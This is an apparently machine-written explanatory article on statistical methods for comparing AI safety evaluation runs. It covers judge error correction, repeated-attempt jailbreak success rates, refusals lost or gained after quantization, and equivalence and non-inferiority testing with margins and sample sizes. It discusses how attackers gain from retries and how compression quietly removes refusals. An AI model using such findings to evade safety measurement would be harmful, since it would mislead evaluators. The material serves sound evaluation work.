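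How a method reaches its verdict also affects accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six published scoring methods with the same judge model and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. Methods that split the decision into parts, for instance by judging refusal and specificity separately, tended to do better than those that asked for one overall verdict.

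A scoring rule can even reverse a result. Abbas and colleagues scored SmolLM2-1.7B in two ways on HaluEval, a test in which models choose between a correct and an invented answer. When they compared the probabilities the model gave each answer's text, the 4-bit version was 9.8 points more accurate than the original. When they listed the answers as A and B and compared the probabilities of the letters, the 4-bit version was 13.6 points less accurate. The correct answer always came first in that list, so a change in the model's preference for the first option could affect the score. Averaging over both orders still gave a loss of 7.3 points.

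Another choice is whether to count unsafe responses individually or to count prompts that produce at least one unsafe response in several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* = 1% and *K* = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues use these numbers to criticise a published comparison of two attacks. One attack had a success rate of 89%, based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the other had a rate of 31%, based on a single response to each prompt.

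The choice matters even when both runs use the same number of attempts. Suppose configuration A always complies with 20% of prompts and always refuses the rest, while configuration B has a 20% chance of complying on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, both have an unsafe rate of 20%. With ten attempts, if a single compliant response makes a prompt count as unsafe, A stays at 20% and B reaches 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly found that Llama 2's success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while its rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The single-response rate describes the risk from a user who asks once, and the 49-attempt rate describes the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

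Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. A judge with a specificity of 95% and independent errors has a 40% chance of labelling at least one of ten safe responses unsafe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that papers state what counts as success, whether a percentage refers to single answers or to requests with at least one success, and how they average across categories of different sizes.

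### Using one judge for both runs

The cheapest remedy is to label both runs with the same judge model, instructions and scoring rule. If the first run is old, the evaluator needs its stored responses and has to pay to label them again. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two judges' unsafe rates for the same Gemini responses differed by 11 points, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part of a request differed by only 1.6 points (11.5 with one judge and 9.9 with the other). An evaluator who used a different judge for each run could have mistaken the gap between the judges for an effect of the configuration.

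A single judge can still make different errors on the two configurations, as the keyword rules did. An easy check for this is to label both runs again with a different kind of judge. If the two judges disagree about the size or direction of the change, people need to read some of the responses.

### Blind human review

Reviewers should not know which configuration produced a response or how the judge labelled it. They also need to read some items that did not flip. The manual review that removed most of the batching flips covered only apparent flips, so it could only lower the flip rate.

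Suppose the judge's verdict flips on 60 of 1,000 prompts. Reviewers read both responses to each of those 60 prompts and to 100 of the other 940. If they find two real changes among the 100 that the judge missed, there are probably about 19 among all 940. This review takes 320 labels, or 640 if two people label every response.

Human labels also vary in quality. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two annotators who saw neither the model's name nor the automatic verdicts agreed on 182 of 183 safety labels. In Abbas and colleagues' study, two annotators sorted the small models' responses into four classes and had a kappa of only 0.38 before they resolved their disagreements.

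### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the measurement model for the true rate:

π = (measured rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimator corrects a measured rate of 12.5% to 10%.

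Each run's correction has to use the error rates for that run's configuration. In the "created" case in the table above, specificity falls to 0.85 in the second run. Correcting both runs with the first run's error rates would change the second run's rate from the measured 21.5% to 22%, and the false rise would grow from 9 points to 12. Using the second run's own specificity would give 10%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Judges labelled two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and an answer key supplied the true labels. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened this gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Youden's J for this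 judge was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model doubles the human labelling. In this case it also gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, because the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/J² as the judge gets worse. A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate, giving them little weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the gap, 14.9 points, was too large.

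When harms are rare, measuring the judge's sensitivity takes many human labels. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points requires roughly 246 truly unsafe responses from each configuration. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a random sample would need about 4,900 human labels per configuration to include that many. Sampling separately by verdict reduces this number, but reviewers must still read enough of the responses the judge labelled safe to find the unsafe ones it missed.

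## Why does a small difference not show that two runs are equivalent?

A small difference between two runs can mean that the runs are alike, but it can also occur because the evaluation used too few prompts or because large changes cancelled out. The usual statistics often look the same in all three cases. In the invented example below, an evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts to a model before and after an update.

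| | Unsafe after the update | Safe after the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe before** | 8 | 3 |
| **Safe before** | 9 | 180 |

The two runs agree on 188 of the 200 prompts, or 94%. Cohen's d is 0.12, which is negligible by convention. Nine verdicts flipped to unsafe and three to safe, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.15. The evaluator could truthfully report high agreement, a negligible effect and no significant difference, and many readers would conclude that the update had not made the model less safe.

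However, the unsafe rate rose from 5.5% to 8.5%, an increase of more than half. The 90% interval for the change, which equivalence tests use, runs from 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points. (The formula is approximate with only 12 flips, so the lower limit just above zero doesn't contradict the exact test.) The data are consistent with anything from almost no change to more than double the unsafe rate, so they can't show that the two versions are equally safe.

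With 2,000 prompts and the same percentages, agreement and d would be unchanged, but the p-value would be below one in ten million.

### No significant difference

Reading the p-value of 0.15 as evidence that the update was harmless would be a mistake. The statisticians Altman and Bland described it in the title of a 1995 note, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

Suppose the update raised the true unsafe rate from 5.5% to 8.5%, with flips as frequent as in the example. The exact test would reach significance in only about 30% of comparisons with 200 prompts, so an evaluator who approved every update without a significant difference would approve this one about 70% of the time. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues more generally that such rules have a high error rate whenever a test has little chance of detecting a real effect. It still defends significance tests,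 because the mistake is to infer from a nonsignificant result that there is no effect.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a non-significant p-value doesn't distinguish between the absence of an effect and a real effect that the data were too weak to reveal. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, adds that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. To show that an effect is negligible, biologists therefore need another tool, such as a confidence interval or an equivalence test.

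*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* goes further and argues that a true effect nearly always exists, so a larger sample would probably have made it significant. This is plausible for language models too, because an update to a model's weights will almost certainly change the probability of an unsafe response to some prompt, if only slightly. Evaluators therefore learn little by asking whether two configurations differ at all, and should ask how large the difference could be.

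### An estimate without its interval

Kaya's study of 4-bit models includes two estimates that are both close to zero but differ greatly in precision. For Llama-3.2-3B, the judge model's verdicts on all 562 prompts showed no change in the rate of harmful replies, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Human labels for a sample of the same replies showed a change of +0.7 points, with an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. The human labels are therefore compatible with anything from a nine-point improvement to an eleven-point deterioration, although the two estimates alone would have made them seem to confirm the judge's result. Their interval is so wide because Kaya labelled only 50 of the 458 pairs of replies on which the judge's verdict had not changed, so each labelled pair represented about nine.

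Public safety benchmarks are small enough for this to matter in ordinary comparisons. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the common ones have between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. In a case study, they examined a 2024 claim that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refuse more harmful requests than other leading models and wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones. They estimated the number of correct responses from a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful, and StrongREJECT, which contains harmful requests.

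| Benchmark | Prompts | o1 correct | Claude correct | Gap (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 313 | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 8.6 | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 313 | 92% | 90% | 2 | 0.38 |

On XSTest, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +9 points. With 250 prompts at these rates, an observed gap has to be about five points to reach significance, and a true gap has to be about seven points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. So the XSTest results can't show either that o1 is better or that the models are equally good.

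The StrongREJECT result was significant with the automated labels but not with human labels. The automated judge scored Claude 11.1 points lower than the humans did and o1 only 4.5 points lower, and this 6.6-point difference accounts for most of the 8.6-point gap between the models. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original paper's overall conclusion because its authors also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

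Their tests treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. If Claude also got all 18 of o1's missed prompts wrong, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.002. If the models never missed the same prompt, the p-value would be about 0.18. The published totals could therefore be strong or weak evidence of a difference, depending on the overlap, and readers need the item-level results to tell which.

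### Flips that cancel

Even a precisely measured net change can hide opposite flips. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the change in a benchmark score as the product of how many results changed and how one-sided the changes were. For safety verdicts, if *f* is the share of flips that go to unsafe,

net change = flip rate × (2*f* − 1)

In the 200-prompt example, the flip rate is 6% and *f* is 9/12, so the net change is 6% × 0.5, or three points.

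Before Dutta and colleagues proposed counting flips in 2024, developers mostly checked that a compressed model's accuracy had stayed about the same. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On multiple-choice tests, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the total by 20% to 40%.

Changes in refusals between two runs can cancel almost completely. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured refusals of 520 harmful prompts before and after compressing a model's working memory (the cache) to 4 bits. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. KIVI is a compression method that introduces smaller errors than the simple method.

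| Model and method | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, simple | 328 | 322 | 50 | 44 | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B, KIVI | 328 | 327 | 31 | 30 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 484 | 491 | 4 | 11 | 2.9% |

With the simple method, Mistral's total fell by only six refusals and Llama's rose by seven, but Mistral had more than six times as many flips as Llama. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would miss the 50 harmful requests that Mistral started to answer. The paper's summary correctly reports that Mistral loses 15.2% of its refusals (50 of 328), but it omits the 44 new refusals that nearly offset that loss in the total.

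Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, surveyed this kind of cancellation on a much larger scale, using published item-by-item results for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each of the 1,707 comparisons is between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark. These are accuracy data, so a flip is a change between a right and a wrong answer, not a change in a safety verdict.

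The median flip rate was 12.0%, which is 5.4 times the median net change of 2.2 points, ignoring its direction. When Singh calculated the ratio separately for each comparison, the median was 3.85. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those, some answers had still changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers on a 198-question test went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

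The survey covered compressed versions that hobbyists and other outsiders had made of models from around 2023, and one company's more recent compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The newer versions had about a third as many flips and about a third of the net change, so there were 5.2 times as many flips as the net change in both groups. Better compression had reduced both quantities without making the net change a better guide to the number of flips.

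The ratio of about five depends on the number of items in the test. If flips were equally likely in each direction, a flip rate of 12% would typically produce a net change of about 2.3 points on a test with 100 items (a ratio of about 5), but only 0.7 points on one with 1,000 (a ratio of about 16). Singh's data also come only from models that people chose to submit or publish, so they don't represent compressed models in general.

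Flips can cancel even more completely between two compressed versions of the same model. Singh made 4-bit versions of four models with two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested each pair on two benchmarks. In the median comparison, the number of flips was 12.7 times the net change. On one mathematics test, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points in accuracy but disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights, and drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher in five of the eight comparisons.

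Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. They counted the questions that a model and its compressed version both answered correctly, and found that compression usually changed the model's behaviour even when it preserved accuracy and the ability to predict text.

### When cancelling flips are harmless

Cancellation doesn't always matter. An evaluator who wants to replicate a published unsafe rate, or forecast how many unsafe responses a service will give in a month, needs only the overall rate. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough when a benchmark closely matches how people will use the model. Harmless rounding errors also cause flips, as Kübler and colleagues point out, so a flip rate of 6% is unremarkable if two runs of the unchanged model differ on 5% of prompts.

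More flips don't always mean a worse model, either. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed versions of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and measured how far each version's token probabilities had moved from the original's. Across all 28, versions that had moved further tended to score lower on benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 that had moved least, distance still correlated with the number of flips (0.94) but not with the benchmark score (0.00). Dutta and colleagues found that versions with more flips were worse at open-ended conversation. Heavily compressed models may account for much of that correlation, although the two studies used different tests.

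These replies are weaker for safety verdicts when the flipped items are not interchangeable. If a model starts refusing a request for an insulting limerick and stops refusing a request for a pipe bomb design, the unsafe rate is unchanged but the model is more dangerous. One person who finds a newly answered request can also publish its wording for others to use. A report can at least show how many requests were newly answered, as *SafeStart* (2026) does by counting the flips in each direction for models with some of their components switched off.

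### Averages over models, categories and languages

Changes in different models can cancel in an average, just as flips do. Abbas and colleagues also measured over-refusal by giving their eight small models 250 harmless prompts. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these prompts at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits. But refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Refusals also rose significantly in one other model and fell significantly in another.

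Pooling can also hide a change in a single model. Across Kaya's three models, 138 replies became harmful at 4 bits and 112 stopped being harmful, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.11). But the increase for Qwen2.5-3B described earlier was clearly significant on its own.

A result can also depend on the kind of prompt. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B showed no net change from the original when Kaya filled in the first words of a compliant answer. On 400 jailbreak prompts without those words, it complied 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, with 54 verdicts flipping away from compliance and 13 flipping toward it.

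A much larger change in one category could go unnoticed in the overall counts of the 200-prompt example. Suppose 20 of the prompts concern weapons, and that none of these had an unsafe response before the update but six did afterwards, while the other 180 prompts had three flips in each direction. The paired table would be the same as in the original example, with a net change of three points, but the unsafe rate for weapons would have risen from 0% to 30%. The exact test for that category alone gives a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for ten categories. The evaluator should test more weapons prompts before concluding that the rate for weapons did or did not change.

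Breaking down the results can't reveal differences in behavior that the prompts don't test. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common datasets consist mostly of short English requests with no follow-up, and cite evidence that safety training in one language doesn't reliably carry over to others. Two runs could have identical verdicts on an English benchmark even if the model in the second run had stopped refusing harmful requests in Swahili.

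Severe failures can also be too rare to appear in the sample. If neither run gives instructions for a nerve agent in response to 200 prompts, both observed rates are zero, but the 95% upper limit for each true rate is still about 1.5%, or 15 in every thousand such requests. An evaluator could not accept that much uncertainty for a harm this serious.

### A threshold in place of a judgement about harm

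Even a precise estimate doesn't show that a difference is acceptable. Someone has to decide how large an increase in unsafe responses would matter, but people often use a conventional threshold instead. In the 200-prompt example, the unsafe rate could double from 5.5% to 11% before d reached 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. That threshold was set without considering what the additional unsafe responses might contain.

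Other common thresholds are arbitrary too. Dutta and colleagues used a two-point limit for a negligible loss of accuracy, which Kübler and colleagues call arbitrary. The 5% threshold for p-values is also arbitrary, as *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17* warns health officials, and a statistically significant difference is not necessarily important.

Singh audited how developers justified 16 claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, drawn from papers on compression methods, official descriptions of models and software vendors' documentation. None of the claims stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number that the developers had measured in the evaluation itself. None came with the item-by-item results that a reader would need to check it.

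Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. Only 11 of the evaluations gave enough information for Singh to assess their size. Ten of those had enough questions to test for equivalence within two points, and whether the eleventh did depends on the assumed flip rate. So the main failing was that nobody had defined "equivalent". The claims are also about accuracy, and a limit chosen for accuracy can't simply be applied to safety. Two points may be a sensible limit for a model that answers half its questions correctly, but it would allow an unsafe rate to rise fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%.

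A declared limit also protects against the opposite mistake of rejecting a harmless update because a difference is statistically significant. With enough prompts, a test will detect differences too small to matter. If an evaluator used a million prompts and 1% of the verdicts flipped, a rise in the unsafe rate from 5.50% to 5.55% would be five standard errors from zero.

In Singh's survey, with an equivalence limit of two points, about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Reporting "no significant difference" for these would have been true but would not have shown that the models were equivalent. The published counts also imply that in 11 comparisons, the compressed model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount that was still small enough to count as equivalent.

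## How can equivalence be tested?

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof of an ordinary significance test, which assumes that two runs have the same underlying unsafe rate unless the data contradict it. The equivalence test instead assumes that the rates differ by at least the equivalence margin, which the evaluator sets in advance as the largest difference that would not matter. The evaluator can call the runs equivalent only if the data rule out that assumption, so using too few prompts makes equivalence harder to claim rather than easier.

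In an equivalence test, the usual 5% threshold limits false approvals, rather than false alarms as in a significance test. *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018), which discusses equivalence tests for passenger-counting devices, describes this as an exchange of the manufacturer's risk and the user's risk. In a safety evaluation, a false alarm burdens the developer, while a false approval puts the people exposed to the model at risk.

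### The two one-sided tests

Donald Schuirmann described the most common procedure in 1987 for comparing how well the body absorbs two versions of a drug. Daniël Lakens published a practical guide for psychologists in 2017. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin *m*, one test has to rule out a rise of *m* or more and the other a fall of *m* or more:

- (net change − *m*)/standard error must be below −1.645
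- (net change + *m*)/standard error must be above 1.645

In the 200-prompt example, the unsafe rate rose by 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.72 points. Suppose the evaluator had declared a margin of 2 points.

1. For a rise of 2 points or more, the statistic is (3 − 2)/1.72 = 0.58, which gives a p-value of 0.72.
2. For a fall of 2 points or more, it is (3 + 2)/1.72 = 2.91, which gives a p-value of 0.002.
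3. Both tests have to succeed, so the larger p-value, 0.72, is the result of the whole procedure.

The data rule out a large improvement but not a large deterioration, so the two versions fail the test.

Together, the two conditions mean that the runs are equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the net change lies between −*m* and +*m*. Here the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, well past the margin of 2. The rule uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate. The true change cannot be both a large rise and a large fall, so at most one test can wrongly pass, and the overall risk stays at 5%.

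This evaluation could not have passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin after 12 flips, whichever way they went. Even if six verdicts had become unsafe and six safe, the 90% interval would have run from −2.8 to +2.8 points.

A failed equivalence test doesn't show that the runs differ by more than the margin. For judges A and B in Larsen's data, the 90% interval for the net change is 1.4 to 4.1 points, assuming the worst case of clustering by prompt. With a margin of 2 points, the result is inconclusive, because the true gap could be on either side of the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the judges' unsafe rates are equivalent.

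### When only a rise matters

A developer would not usually reject an update for making a model safer. In that case, only the first test, called a non-inferiority test, is needed. The update passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin, however far the lower end extends.

Suppose an update changes 60 of 1,000 verdicts, 50 from unsafe to safe and 10 from safe to unsafe. The unsafe rate falls by 4 points, with an interval from −5.3 to −2.7. The two versions are not equivalent within 2 points, but the new one is non-inferior. The 200-prompt update fails the non-inferiority test as well as the equivalence test, because its upper limit of 5.8 points is above the 2-point margin.

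The two-sided test is still right for a replication, or for replacing one judge with another, because an unsafe rate that is too low would also be an error. A model that refuses every request would pass a non-inferiority test on harmful prompts, so a developer can add a second non-inferiority test on the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because no statistical rule sets it. In the study of scaffolds, Gringras chose 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Gringras also notes that the significance of this margin depends on the starting rate. For example, it would let an unsafe rate triple from 1% to 3%.

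Some researchers justify a margin by comparing it with other differences in the same data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the tests at 3 and 7 points. This is a reasonable way to decide whether two models belong in the same group, but it would be a poor way to set a safety margin, since an increase in harmful answers isn't acceptable just because another model is far worse.

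An operator can instead base the safety margin on the number of additional unsafe responses it would accept. If a service receives 50,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows 1,000 more unsafe responses. An operator who would accept no more than 50 needs a margin of 0.1 points. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the requests users send, which is rarely true of public benchmarks.

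The acceptable number also depends on what the responses contain. An operator might accept 2 points for reproduced song lyrics but only a small fraction of a point for weapon instructions. If every category has to pass its own test, no correction for multiple tests is needed, because the update would be wrongly approved only if a category that had got worse passed by mistake. However, safe updates fail more often under this rule. With ten independent categories and an 80% chance of passing in each, a safe update would pass all ten only 11% of the time.

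A relative margin scales with the starting rate. A developer could require that the unsafe rate rise by no more than a fifth, which allows a rise of 1 percentage point at a starting rate of 5% and 0.2 points at 1%. With this margin, rare harms need far larger tests. If verdicts flip about as often as unsafe responses occur, a non-inferiority test needs roughly 3,100 prompts at an unsafe rate of 5%, 15,500 at 1% and 155,000 at 0.1%.

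Setting the margin in units of Cohen's d avoids choosing a number of percentage points, but it has all the problems of d. A margin of 0.1 would allow the unsafe rate to rise from 50% to 55%, from 1% to about 2.3%, or from 0.1% to about 0.75%. A margin in units of d_z is worse, because the difference it allows grows with the flip rate. A d_z of 0.1 corresponds to about 2 percentage points if 4% of verdicts flip and 4 points if 16% do, so an evaluator could make the test easier to pass by using a noisier judge.

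The margin should also be smaller than any effect the evaluator would act on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand a problem to a tool, tests for equivalence within 5 points but treats 5 points as the threshold for a real effect. The paper acknowledges that a difference at that threshold is compatible with its finding of equivalence.

### How many prompts a test needs

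Before running an evaluation, the evaluator can calculate how many prompts would give a good chance of passing if the two configurations really have the same unsafe rate. The calculation needs only the margin and the expected flip rate, because the variance of the net change is then the flip rate divided by the number of prompts. Singh uses the formula

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate/*m*²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing. With a flip rate of 6% and a margin of 2 points, the result is 928 prompts.

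A sample of 928 prompts is the correct size for a non-inferiority test but too small for an equivalence test. If there is no true difference, each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time. One fails when the observed change is too high and the other when it is too low, so the failure rates add up to 40% and the equivalence test passes only 60% of the time.

For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the sample-size formula. *Automatic Passenger Counting* gives the formula in this form. The requirement rises to 1,285 prompts, and all of Singh's figures for equivalence within a given margin should be about 39% higher.

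| Flip rate | Non-inferiority, 2 points | Equivalence, 2 points | Non-inferiority, 1 point | Equivalence, 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 429 | 1,237 | 1,713 |
| 6% | 928 | 1,285 | 3,710 | 5,139 |
| 12% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,420 | 10,277 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, and doubling the flip rate doubles that number. Singh emphasises that the difficulty of a benchmark doesn't enter the formula. The GPQA question set is harder than MMLU, but compressed models typically flipped only 4.8% of results on GPQA, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. Under the formula, a 2-point margin requires 749 questions like those in GPQA or 2,164 like those in MMLU. Treating the two MMLU runs as unpaired would raise the MMLU figure to 7,727.

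A small true difference also increases the number of prompts needed, as Singh notes, because the test has to distinguish that difference from the margin. If an update raises the true unsafe rate by 1 point, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and a 6% flip rate needs about 3,700 prompts, compared with 928 if the rate is unchanged. A developer who expects a slight deterioration should plan for the larger sample.

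Two runs of the original configuration are enough to measure the noise floor, which gives a first estimate of the flip rate. If the two runs differ on 12% of prompts, a comparison with a new configuration will probably need at least 2,570 prompts for a 2-point margin. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the variance from random sampling. With four responses per prompt, about 640 prompts might be enough if the two configurations behave alike on every prompt, although the total number of responses would be the same.

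More repetitions can't replace a varied set of prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* based its equivalence test on three overall scores for each condition, one from each run. The runs differed only because of randomness on the server, so their spread doesn't reflect how the result might change with other problems. The spread was also so small that Cohen's d between runs exceeded 30 in another comparison. A paired test on the study's 5,000 problems would have been stronger, but the researchers couldn't run one because they had not linked each problem's results across conditions. Evaluators can avoid this by storing an identifier with every verdict.

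### Few flips or none

The standard formula for the interval is unreliable when there are few flips. Robert Newcombe developed another method for paired proportions, which builds the interval from the Wilson intervals for the two rates and adjusts for the correlation between them. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, uses this method to test whether success rates are equivalent within 3 points. For the 200-prompt example, Newcombe's method gives an interval of 0.0 to 6.3 points, and the standard formula gives 0.2 to 5.8. A difference this small could still change the result of a test close to the margin.

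If no verdict flips at all, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the evaluator had proved that the runs were identical. The rule of three gives a more sensible limit. If the true flip rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no flips in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives almost exactly

upper 95% limit = 3/*n*

The rule applies to any event that never occurred, not just to flips, so for 200 prompts it gives the 1.5% limit quoted earlier for nerve agent instructions. To show that a model gives such instructions less than once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator needs 30,000 prompts with no cases.

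The net change can't exceed the flip rate, so the rule also limits the net change. An evaluator who sees no flips in 150 prompts can conclude that the unsafe rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The table's figure of 1,285 prompts is much higher because it was calculated for a flip rate of 6%. Both calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If all 150 were blatant requests that the model always refuses, the absence of flips would be little evidence about borderline requests.

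### Equivalent on average

The scaffolding study shows how much the result of an equivalence test depends on what the evaluator averages over. Gringras registered the 2-point margin before collecting the data, and the October 2026 version analyses 60,112 responses. The ReAct scaffold lets a model reason in steps and call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises each answer before the first copy revises it. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

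Pooled over all six models and four benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points. The 90% intervals were −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both were equivalent to direct use. Map-reduce, which had the 7.3-point loss described earlier, was not equivalent to direct use.

The next table shows the change in the share of safe responses for each benchmark, in percentage points with 90% intervals. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and the sycophancy questions test whether a model gives in to a user's stated opinion. The last benchmark mostly tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

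| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons are equivalent within 2 points: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and the multi-agent scaffold on the last. Using the same intervals, one comparison would be equivalent within 1 point, five within 3 and six within 5. The multi-agent scaffold's pooled result combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on sycophancy and TruthfulQA. If BBQ had supplied half of the questions and the other benchmarks a sixth each, the pooled change would have been −2.8 points, and the scaffold would have failed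 the equivalence test.

Eight of the 12 comparisons pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin, because some scaffolds failed the equivalence test by improving the score. One of these improvements, map-reduce's gain of 6.7 points on XSTest and OR-Bench, is misleading. Three quarters of the prompts there are harmless, and refusing them counts as an error. On the unsafe prompts, Llama 4 refused 83.2% of the time under map-reduce, down from 94.4%. A developer worried about harmful answers should run the test on the unsafe prompts alone.

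Results broken down by benchmark can still hide differences between models. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by only 0.2 points, and the interval extended past the 2-point margin by less than 0.1 points. But this average combines the opposite changes described earlier, a fall of 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and a rise of 18.8 for Llama 4. With slightly more data, the test might well have found map-reduce equivalent to direct use on this benchmark, a conclusion that would have been badly wrong for both of those models despite being true of the average. An evaluator who plans to deploy one model needs an equivalence test for that model.

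### Significant and equivalent

The pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were statistically significant (p = 0.017) and also equivalent within 2 points. Singh's survey had the same combination of results. They are compatible because the significance test shows that the change is probably not zero, and the equivalence test shows that it is smaller than the margin.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent. It compared how well 12 models solve logic puzzles in English and in Korean. Three types of puzzle had the same puzzles in both languages, which gave 900 pairs for each model. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models. Three did better in English and one in Korean, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. All 12 models were equivalent in the two languages within the declared margin of 10 points.

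That margin is the tolerance Choi and colleagues used when they adjusted puzzle difficulty, accepting any accuracy within 10 points of the target for each level. It makes sense for deciding whether the choice of language matters as much as the difficulty level does. It would be far too wide for unsafe responses, since a model could go from 1% unsafe to almost 11% and still count as equivalent.

Readers who prefer a different margin can use the tightest one the data support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. This is 5.8 points for the 200-prompt update and 1.2 points for ReAct's pooled effect. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the 4.8-point gap between languages, the published p-value implies a tightest margin of about 8 points, so it would have failed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. For non-inferiority, the tightest margin is the upper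 end of the interval for the unsafe rate.

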